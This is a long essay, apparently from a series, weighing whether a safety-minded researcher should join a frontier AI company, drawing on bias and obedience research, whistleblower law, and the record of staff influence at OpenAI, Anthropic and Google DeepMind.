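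No experimenter has offered real jobs at AI companies to randomly chosen people and compared their beliefs with everyone else's, so Hanna has no measured bias to subtract from her estimates. For a sense of scale, she could borrow the 4.7 points from the replication of Exley's experiment and lower her chance of moving to safety from 50% to 45.3%. Her total would fall from +2.2 to +1.5, and the job would still look good. A bias of that size would change her answer only if it affected several of her estimates at once. The laboratory results don't rule that out, since each experiment tested one judgement at a time.

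### People who refuse

None of these experiments involved people turning down a well-paid job they thought was harmful. But they tested other motives besides money, and some of those would push people towards refusing such a job.

Suppose Hanna has a friend, Milan, who organises protests outside AI companies and has just turned down a safety job at one of them. He gave up a large salary, which is good evidence that he means what he says but not much evidence that he is right. Someone who could never have got an offer gives up nothing by refusing to work there, and someone who earns a living as a critic has a financial stake of their own.

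Milan's friends are nearly all campaigners, and he would lose many of them if he joined. Loyalty can change what people see even when nobody is paying them. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a rough football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Students from each university counted fewer fouls by their own team than students from the other university did. Milan may similarly notice the companies' broken promises but overlook his own movement's exaggerated claims. Like the unions and school boards, he can also choose his comparison. He might compare a company with a world where nobody builds powerful AI, while Hanna compares it with the worst rival she can think of.

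Milan may also be protecting his self-image. Vu and colleagues found evidence that people avoid information partly to keep thinking well of themselves, and a person can do that by refusing a job as well as by taking one. Milan has never asked what the safety team he turned down works on. If he learned that it had found a dangerous flaw in a model and got it fixed, he might feel some obligation to help. Grossman and Hua report that people often do look for information when it won't add to their obligations, so he may read every account of a safety researcher who quit in disgust and still think of himself as well informed.

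Dana and colleagues concluded that many people who gave up the dollar didn't especially care what the stranger received, but felt they had to be generous when the harm was in plain view. This is uncomfortable for Milan too, because someone could refuse an AI job to avoid feeling guilty about helping to build the model, and then do nothing else to make a catastrophe less likely. Milan does at least organise protests. He could test himself by asking whether he would still refuse if he were sure that joining would lower the risk and that nobody would ever know he had joined.

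Kunda thought that many changes of attitude come from a wish not to feel like a fool. She relied on evidence that people who freely argue for something they disbelieve start to believe it. That evidence weakened in 2024, when David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues published a repeat of the standard experiment in 39 laboratories with almost 4,900 participants. People who wrote an essay for a policy they opposed did become more favourable to it than people who wrote about something neutral. But if they were trying to justify their own choice, the effect should have been larger when they felt free to refuse, and it was not.

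So arguing for a position may shift people's views even if the theory is wrong about why. Milan argues against the companies at every meeting, and Hanna will have to explain her job at dinner parties if she joins. But a four-year share grant might bend her judgement far more or far less than his friends' approval bends his, and no one has measured either effect.

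## Whether people object or resign when they said they would

Hanna answers most of these worries by saying that she will object if the company does something reckless, and resign if nobody listens. This makes the job look safer, because it limits how much harm she could do there. But she is predicting how she will behave in a few years, when she will like her colleagues and still be waiting to receive some of her shares. Researchers have compared predictions like this with what people do.

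### Predicting one's own courage

In 2012, Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange published an experiment on students in Amsterdam. A stern, formally dressed experimenter told each student that he had kept six people in complete isolation in Rome. They had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had ignored two who asked to stop. He said he now wanted to repeat the study on students, and asked the student to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to volunteer, without mentioning the bad effects. He then left the student alone in a room with a computer, a mailbox, and forms for reporting the study to an ethics committee.

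Of the 149 students, 77% wrote the message, 14% refused, and 9% reported the study. The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. 4% said they would write the message, and 65% said they would report the study.

Most of those who reported the study did so after writing the message. Only five of the 149 both refused to write it and reported the study, the closest match in the experiment to Hanna's plan to object openly and then leave. Participants could stop at any time without penalty, so refusing and reporting should have been easier for them than objecting and leaving would be for her.

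Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, ran a similar experiment with 600 students in Palermo. This time the experimenter said that his career mattered more than a person's safety. When students read a description of the situation, 86% said they would refuse to write the message, but only 21% of those who faced it refused. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because asking "What would you do?" hints that something is wrong. Some of those who obeyed may also have thought they were just doing the experimenter a favour.

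When two other students in the room refused, 76% of the Palermo students refused too. When the experimenter only mentioned that the previous student had refused, 26% refused, which wasn't reliably different from 21%. So Hanna might find it much easier to object if a colleague objected in the same meeting, but reading about someone who resigned from another company might not help her much.

Some people refused for reasons other than principle. When writing the message also meant attending a series of long meetings, 59% refused. One person who refused called the research useful and valuable but didn't want to go to the meetings.

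*Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) found that in more ordinary situations too, people consistently overestimated how generously they would behave, but predicted other people's behaviour much better. In one of the studies, described in *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013), 83% of students said they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming charity drive. The students expected 56% of their peers to buy one, and 43% did. This seems to be partly because people consider how others usually behave when they predict someone else's behaviour, but are reluctant to do so when they predict their own.

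People also underestimate how much circumstances will affect them. Balcetis and Dunning asked students to predict whether they would help someone pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle. The students put their own chance of helping at about 90%, whether alone or in a group, though they expected other people to help less in a group. In reality, 50% helped when alone and 23% in a group. Jarrett (2012), in *Why we’re better at predicting other people’s behaviour than our own*, reports the same pattern for donating money in a bad mood and for cheating when nobody could find out.

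But people don't always overestimate their own virtue. *Revisiting the moral forecasting error* (Bø and Sjåstad, 2024) repeated an earlier experiment in which people cheated less on a maths task than they had predicted. The result held in large samples from Canada and the United States, but not with a different test of honesty. Doing nothing may have been the honest option in the maths task, whereas Hanna would have to do something difficult and conspicuous.

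The best evidence from real workplaces is less dramatic than the experiments. *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia and compared hypothetical decisions to report wrongdoing with actual ones. Mostly the same factors affected both, but fear of retaliation mattered more in actual decisions than people expected, and so did compliance measures such as training and a code of conduct, which encouraged reporting. Oelrich found no sign that senior people were more likely to report. If that applies at AI companies, a promotion may not make it easier for Hanna to speak up.

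Hanna's total of +2.2 assumed that she would certainly leave if she hadn't moved to safety after three years. The move had a 0.5 chance of failing, and staying another three years would be worth -4.8 units. If she is 90% likely to leave, the total falls only to about +2.0. If she is 21% likely to leave, like the Palermo students who refused, it falls to +0.3. A short writing task is a poor guide to a career, so she shouldn't take the +0.3 literally. But she could follow Dunning's advice and ask what people in her position usually do, or let someone who knows her make the prediction.

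### Staying after bad news

Hanna would also have to recognise that things had gone wrong, which may be harder if she chose the job herself and defended it to her friends. Researchers call the tendency to put more into a failing plan "escalation of commitment". In the classic experiment, *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), business students imagined running a company and gave research money to one of its two divisions. They then learned how that division had performed and divided up another $20 million. Those who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. Students who had chosen a successful division, or inherited someone else's choice, gave that division less than $10 million.

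The effect might be weaker than this suggests. Białek and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate the experiment with 365 people in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, but participants simply invested more in the more promising projects. A later preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for the original result. But a 2012 review of more than 160 studies, by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. So Hanna has some reason to expect that leaving will be harder after three years than after three months, but less reason to think that being responsible for the choice will keep her there.

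Hanna may also never face a decision as clear as the one in the experiment. The company might shorten a safety test by a week, then release a model with a promise to finish the test later, then drop the promise. If she accepts each change because it is only slightly worse than the last, she could eventually accept something she would have resigned over on her first day.

Milan might also fail to change his mind when he said he would. He has told everyone at his protests that no decent person would work at these companies, but he used to say he would change his mind if one of them agreed to let an outside body stop its training runs. If one did, he might find a new objection rather than admit in public that he had changed his mind.

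### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation that is getting worse, which he called exit, and staying to try to change it, which he called voice. He thought voice works better when people can credibly threaten to leave, because managers then have more reason to listen. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most may go first, and those who remain will complain less.

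Loyalty can keep people around long enough to argue, but it can also make their arguments easy to ignore. If Hanna's managers are sure she would never leave, they can listen politely and carry on. Hirschman pointed out that an organisation can also weaken the threat of resignation by making it expensive to leave, and that people may then be afraid even to mention leaving.

Another weakness of Hanna's threat is that it conflicts with her estimate of the harm she would do. She counted only 0.3 of that harm because the company could mostly replace her. But if it could replace her that easily, losing her would do it little damage, and her managers would have little reason to make concessions to keep her. If they would make big concessions, she is probably hard to replace, and the job does more harm than she allowed for.

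Hirschman also considered organisations whose work affects people whether or not they belong to them. Even after resigning, Hanna would have to live with whatever the company built. People in this position may think that leaving will make things worse. They may then feel more obliged to stay as the organisation deteriorates, when they have the most reason to go. Sometimes they will be right, but an official who just wants to keep an interesting job can use the same argument.

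Hirschman had the Vietnam War in mind, and drew on James Thomson's article *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Thomson, an East Asia specialist who had worked in the State Department and the White House, asked why so many officials with doubts about the war had said so little. He blamed what he called the effectiveness trap. Officials valued their reputation for being effective, and they could lose it by objecting too often or too strongly. So they gave way on the current issue to keep their influence for a later one, and when that came up, they had the same reason to give way again.

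The trap also kept them from resigning. An official who stayed might prevent a few bad things and perhaps bring about a few good ones, and would lose even that small chance by leaving. Thomson thought this made it easy to rationalise staying. He thought the trap affected more than just ambitious young officials, since some of those who kept silent were rich, famous and near the end of their careers.

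Even officials who spoke up could have no effect. George Ball, the under secretary of state, regularly argued against escalating the war, and his colleagues came to treat him as the official devil's advocate. As Thomson described it, Ball could feel that he had done his duty, the others could feel that they had heard the other side, and the policy didn't change. A company could treat its best-known safety researcher the same way without intending to. Hanna might then hear that researcher object in meetings and take it as a sign that the company was listening.

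Thomson was explaining a policy he opposed, and he couldn't show that louder objections would have ended the war. Some officials who kept quiet may have prevented something worse. But his account suggests that when people say they are saving their influence for something important, it would be useful for Hanna to ask what they have already used it for.

The nonprofit has an effectiveness trap too. It can test a company's unreleased models only with the company's permission, so its staff may soften a critical report to keep their access for next year. Hanna would have less money at stake there, but she might still learn to temper her criticism.

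Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and thought the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using it. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb, so he asked to go home and left the project. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he described why others who shared some of his doubts had stayed. Many were curious to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some thought using the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to work for international control afterwards. A few agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that leaving would damage their careers.

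Rotblat thought that even these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists were untroubled by the question and happy to let others decide how to use their work. This is one man's recollection after forty years, and it is hard to check. But the reasons he reported would be familiar at an AI company, including the plan to finish building the technology first and argue about its control later.

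His own exit had little immediate effect, and the project carried on. Security officers suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the project, stayed and objected. In July 1945 he and about 70 others signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender on published terms. Truman did not see the petition before the bombing.

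Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. His reason for joining depended on a fact about Germany, and he could tell when it changed. Hanna's reasons are vaguer. If she is joining to "help things go well", it is hard to say what she could learn that would make her leave.

### What objecting costs at an AI company

Suppose Hanna's package is worth $600,000 a year, including $280,000 in shares. If she resigned after two years, she would give up $560,000 in unvested shares, or $1.12 million if the share price had doubled by then. So the better the company does, the more it costs her to leave, and it may be doing well because of the decision she objects to.

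Until May 2024, employees who left OpenAI could lose their vested equity, which for many was most of their wealth. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that month that they risked this if they refused to sign an exit agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and said the equity had made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

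Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause, hadn't known about it, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with similar terms that carried his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual, and dropped the clause from its standard exit papers. The reversal came just after several well-known safety researchers had resigned, so it is hard to tell how much was due to the reporting and how much to staff pressure.

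Selling shares was still a problem for people who left OpenAI. The company was private, so shareholders could generally sell only when it arranged a sale, and its rules had let it treat former staff less favourably. In June 2024 it said that current and former employees would be able to take part in sales on the same terms. This is less of a concern for staff at a publicly traded company, who can sell vested shares on the open market once any initial restrictions end.

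In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had included promises not to criticise the company. McCandlish said that people who had signed them were free to disclose that, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the promises against anyone raising safety concerns. In 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had barred some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year after they left, while continuing to pay them. This makes a threat to join a rival less immediate, though it wouldn't stop anyone from moving to a nonprofit.

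These changes left ordinary confidentiality agreements in place. Hanna could say after leaving that she thought the company was reckless, but if the evidence was in an unpublished test result, she might be unable to show anyone. Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret, such as how to steal a model's files or use the model to make a weapon. But a critic who can't give details is easy to dismiss, and colleagues who could confirm the story would be bound by the same agreement.

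In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to allow criticism and to set up anonymous ways to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. They pointed out that most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about weren't yet illegal.

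### What the law protects

California has since partly filled this gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids companies that train the largest models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The danger doesn't have to involve breaking the law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model doing one of a few things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

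The largest companies must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, update them every month on any investigation, and pass their reports to directors at least every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Hanna would have qualified in the safety job she applied for, but she probably wouldn't on the training team. That undermines one of her better reasons for taking the job, that she might notice a secret training run before the safety team did.

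She would still have some protection, because an older California law covers any employee who tells the government or a manager about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. SB 53 requires the largest companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, so if Hanna's company broke its framework, she could report that as a breach of the law. If the framework allowed what she had seen, she would have a much weaker case.

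Both laws protect reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but neither gives her a general right to take documents to a journalist. Federal securities law also protects people who report that a company has misled its investors, and gives further protection to staff at publicly traded companies. It could cover a report of false statements about safety if they mattered to investors, but not a report of a danger the company had honestly disclosed.

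The European rules protect more people. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It covers all kinds of workers, including contractors, former employees and job applicants, so someone in Hanna's role would qualify if she worked at the company's office in Dublin or Paris. She could report to the company or directly to the authorities, and the European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. But she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company was breaking the law, which is harder to judge than whether it is being reckless.

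Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, where the law has protected workers since July 1999 if they report something because they reasonably believe it is likely to endanger someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Contracts can't override this protection. Going to the press is harder to justify than telling an employer or a regulator, and a worker still has to persuade a tribunal that a danger from a future AI model was likely enough for the protection to apply.

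Most of these protections apply only after the harm is done. A company that punishes Hanna illegally might have to compensate her two years later, after the model she was worried about had been released. None of these laws protects someone who resigns simply because she disagrees with the company's plans. She would lose her unvested shares, and the company could legally replace her with the runner-up.

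## What safety-minded staff have changed at AI companies

Hanna could speak up, keep her job and still change nothing. Staff who worry about AI have been trying to influence these companies for about a decade, so she can check how well they did. Even when they got what they asked for, the company might have done the same thing without them. She also needs to know how much power they had, because many had far more than she would.

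### OpenAI

The people who founded Anthropic had a lot of power at OpenAI. Dario Amodei was vice-president of research and had led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. He and several colleagues disagreed with OpenAI's other leaders about how to develop and sell such models safely. They left around the end of 2020 and started Anthropic.

OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic already had a chatbot but had held it back, and even Ngo, a harsh critic, gives it credit for that. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have slowed it down, or they might have lost the same arguments for another two years. By leaving, they got a company they could run as they liked. They also took many of OpenAI's most worried researchers with them, as Hirschman would have predicted, and gave OpenAI a serious competitor. Karpf wrote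 in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race.

OpenAI's staff had a lot of influence in November 2023, when nearly all of them wanted the same thing. The nonprofit board fired Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

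Without that threat, Altman would probably have gone to Microsoft with whoever wanted to follow him, so the staff seem to have decided the outcome. But many were loyal to Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly, and the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, so concern about safety wasn't what united them. Safety-minded employees can't expect that kind of support, and it may be used against them.

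Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, voted to fire Altman and then signed the letter asking for his return. He also led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and publicly promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Few safety researchers have been in a stronger position. Yet Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

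The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20% was a share of OpenAI's computing power in 2023. If that power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total.

Leike and Sutskever resigned within hours of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Kokotajlo, who had left that April, told Fortune in August that about half of the company's roughly 30 AGI safety researchers had gone.

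OpenAI's safety staff may have achieved more by leaving than by asking for computing power. Within two weeks of Leike's resignation, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member at first, but left that September, when Kolter became its chair. OpenAI also dropped the exit terms that had threatened former employees' shares. The resignations gave the company more reason to make these changes quickly, though journalists and senators were also pressing it.

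OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since. In October 2024 it closed a team that advised on readiness for AGI, and in February 2026 it closed a smaller one that promoted the company's mission. Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work, and in 2026 Kolter counted about 200 safety staff, far more than Superalignment ever had. But his count covers more than research, so it doesn't show that the research Leike cared about has recovered.

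Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, returned in September 2026 with much more formal power. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and Kolter's committee, according to the foundation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He didn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion.

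A reader of the statement quoted OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, which lets the committee halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Another reader pointed out that most of the danger comes from training models and using them internally, before any release. A further reason for doubt is that in 2023 OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Altman but couldn't keep him out.

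Ngo thinks working with OpenAI has led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to act with too little integrity. He expects Christiano to avoid speaking frankly about AI companies. Christiano had signed OpenAI's restrictive exit agreement in 2021 and hadn't addressed it publicly until a reader asked. One reader who had worried about this found his explanation reasonable. Another thought it was fine for some thoughtful people to give up their public voice for influence inside a powerful institution, as long as others stayed independent.

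### Anthropic

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is probably the best example of safety-minded people changing several companies at once. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models. The people who wanted this ran the company, so they didn't have to persuade a reluctant boss. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example and say the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

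Some of this would have happened anyway. The British government asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a second summit in Seoul, many more companies promised to write them. But Anthropic gave the others a policy to copy, and probably a reason to write their own sooner.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It also turned some of its most demanding measures, such as protecting its models from theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if it paused while less careful rivals kept going, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in making promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

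Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, and still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. An escape clause already let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. They decided that an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on the risks from its models, though it still mostly assesses itself.

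Others were less forgiving. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Those employees were probably sincere. The hiring manager may be equally sincere when describing the company's current promises to Hanna, so she should ask who can change them. Having safety-minded people in charge didn't protect the old promise. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, had spent years funding research on AI risk before joining Anthropic. He may have learned that the old promise was unworkable, or his views may have shifted to suit his employer, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

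Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down a little. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, called for laws to slow the development of AI and described what the company was already doing voluntarily. Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and alignment work hadn't improved enough by then. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

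Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. That is a lot, given that Olson counted only about 373 safety staff at four leading companies, though the definitions may differ. Many of those moved came from the teams that train the models. This is the best evidence so far for Hanna's plan, because if she had joined Anthropic's training team a year ago, the company might have moved her to safety work. But she couldn't have counted on it, and other companies haven't announced anything similar.

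It is hard to tell how much of this was due to staff. In early September, Coxon resigned from Anthropic's pretraining team, which works on the first and largest stage of training. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, reported that Coxon's posts had received millions of views and that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to ban superintelligence. Days later, Amodei published his first essay calling for slower progress, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He may well have started writing it before Coxon left, so the timing doesn't show that the resignation prompted it. The first reason he gave for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

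Outside pressure also grew that autumn. METR published its estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic wasn't a safe AI company, and more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside the company's offices on the day its shares began trading. Any of this could have influenced Amodei, or he could have acted on his own judgement. Coxon's case suggests that someone in a job like Hanna's can attract a lot of attention by leaving, though most people who resign don't.

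The delay may also have been a small sacrifice. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that smaller-scale research would continue and make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require at least 60. Amodei, however, considers six weeks a substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have minded. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the shares rose 15.9% that day.

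In October 2026, Anthropic also gave six outsiders from METR access much like an employee's. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR. If such arrangements become more common, a nonprofit like the one that has offered Hanna a job could give her some of the access that people join AI companies to get, without giving her shares in the company.

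Amodei thinks Anthropic can raise standards at other companies partly through the people it hires. When recruits say they joined because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. He has an obvious reason to believe this, and nobody has checked it independently. But Hanna can try it before joining any company, by turning down this offer and saying why.

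### Google

Google's staff have protested mainly about military work, and less about catastrophic risks. The protests are still a useful comparison because employees of the same company asked for similar things several times and got different results.

In 2018 Google was helping the US military use AI to analyse drone footage through Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to pull out, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It would probably have renewed otherwise, since emails obtained by journalists showed managers hoped the work would grow from about $15 million to $250 million a year. The military continued Project Maven with other companies, including Palantir.

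Later protests at Google failed. In 2021, Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 people after employees held sit-ins against the contract in April 2024. The next month, about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts, and TIME reported in August that they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

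The signatories made up just under 5% of the workforce at Google's parent company in 2018 and about 5% of DeepMind in 2024, so the share of staff who signed doesn't explain the difference. But 4,000 people are much harder to ignore than 200, and in 2018 some of them were visibly leaving while Google was competing hard for AI researchers. Google could also give its staff what they wanted that year by letting one small contract expire. By 2024, Google had laid off 12,000 people and shown that it would fire protesters. The contracts were also worth more, and executives could point to rivals that wanted the work.

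### When alignment researchers got their way

Safety-minded researchers have probably changed the technology more than they have changed company policy. Ngo thinks much of that change was for the worse. In *What just happened?*, he argues that people who set out to make AI safe did much of the work that made it powerful.

Ngo's main example is training on human feedback. Around 2018, Christiano, Leike and Geoffrey Irving were each developing a way for people to supervise AI that was more capable than they were, but the method they actually built with Amodei was this simpler one. Amodei pushed for bigger models partly because he wanted one that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. Other alignment researchers at OpenAI worked on WebGPT, a model that looked things up online, partly because they hoped this would make it more honest. Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much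 of WebGPT's code, and a researcher from that time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

Irving moved to DeepMind in 2019 and helped persuade it to take large language models seriously. He later led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback. Anthropic's first paper described building a general language assistant as a way to study alignment.

Researchers at these companies often justified speeding up one part of AI development with a version of the overhang argument, which holds that making the easy improvements now leaves fewer to cause a sudden jump later. Ngo objects that they applied this argument to whatever they happened to be working on and assumed that something else would hold progress back. One person sped up algorithms and another encouraged investment, each relying on limits that their colleagues were removing. The most plausible limit left was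 the supply of chips, but Ellen pointed out that the companies' own demand was expanding that supply.

Christiano has defended the work on human feedback. He thinks the method made little difference to the boom that followed ChatGPT, because ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. He also thinks that holding the method back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then react more suddenly. In his view, it is safer for the first transformative models to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because companies would have less room to scale up quickly afterwards.

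Ngo answers the first point with OpenAI's own results. People preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from good examples. That seems like a strong reply, though the researcher Beth Barnes suggested that the smaller model had probably learned to please those particular raters. On the second point, Christiano could be right about any single delay, but the argument is much less convincing when people apply it to every kind of progress at once.

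Ngo thinks that people, himself included, were finding reasons for what they already wanted to do. He is less confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and doesn't claim to know that it was.

Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to supervise very capable AI, took the criticism seriously. Marks would have made the same choices as Christiano and agreed that it would be time to change course if those choices had made things worse, but wasn't convinced that they had. Today's models could do a lot of damage and mostly don't, and people can still monitor much of their reasoning in plain language. Marks gives safety work some of the credit for this, while Ngo attributes most of it to luck. Marks conceded that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in hindsight.

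Another reader suggested that companies would have fixed the obvious problems anyway, because they can't easily sell a model that misbehaves. If so, safety researchers who fix such problems sooner mostly help the company move faster, and should instead work on problems it has no commercial reason to notice. Someone replied that a company may want to fix a problem long before governments would agree to pause AI development until it is fixed, so fixing it early could still improve safety.

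Ngo's history also weakens the case for Hanna's discount for replaceability. Ngo points out that if OpenAI's researchers hadn't built a chatbot, the people most likely to build one were other researchers who were worried about AI. Both groups could excuse their work by telling themselves that someone else would do it anyway.

### What the record leaves out

Estimates of what would otherwise have happened are guesses, because nobody can observe an OpenAI whose safety researchers all stayed or a Google whose employees kept quiet about drones. The guesses are more reliable for a single contract than for the whole course of AI development.

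Some successes never become public. One came out only because a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff replied to Ngo's post in 2026. According to this person, the company was coaching researchers around 2018 to dismiss questions about existential risk as science fiction. After months of intensive internal lobbying, staff could acknowledge the risk more openly and the safety team could publish more. The resistance had come from middle managers who didn't realise that AGI might be near, not from the top. There are presumably many similar cases, including some in which a company fixed dangerous flaws that it can't discuss. Managers must also have quietly refused many requests.

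People who discuss the record choose their examples selectively. Amodei writes that Anthropic's history "validates the overall strategy" and mentions the revenue it has given up. Ngo starts with ChatGPT, while Milan would start with the abandoned pause and might not mention the researchers Anthropic moved to safety work. Marks adds that the effects of acting are easier to see than the effects of refraining, which makes people who joined and acted look more important than people who stayed away.

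Hanna could reduce this problem by starting with requests instead of results. For example, she could list every open letter that staff at the leading companies have signed since 2018, then look up what happened to each. This would still miss private requests, but neither side would have picked the cases.

### What seems to go with influence

The public cases are too few for statistics, but they differ in useful ways.

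| What people wanted | Who wanted it | Cost to the company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An end to Google's drone contract, 2018 | About 4,000 staff | A small contract and hopes of larger ones | Google let it expire |
| Altman's return, 2023 | Nearly all of OpenAI's staff | Far less than losing them | The board gave way |
| The promised computing power, 2023–24 | A team led by a co-founder | A large share of a scarce resource | OpenAI mostly refused |
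| Fairer exit terms at OpenAI, 2024 | Former staff, with press coverage | Very little | OpenAI changed them within days |
| An end to Google's military contracts, 2024 | About 200 DeepMind staff | Large contracts | Google kept them |
| A slower pace at Anthropic, 2026 | The chief executive, some staff and outside critics | At least six weeks | Anthropic delayed a training run |

The most important factor seems to be what the company stood to lose, as staff usually got their way when agreeing required little of it or refusing would have harmed it badly. A credible threat to leave is one way to make refusing more harmful, and the threat was most credible in 2023, when the staff already had somewhere to go. Acting in larger numbers helps mainly because the company would lose more people if they left. Seniority is less reliable than it looks. Sutskever and Leike were about as senior as safety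 researchers get and still couldn't get their computing power, while Amodei could delay a training run because he ran the company.

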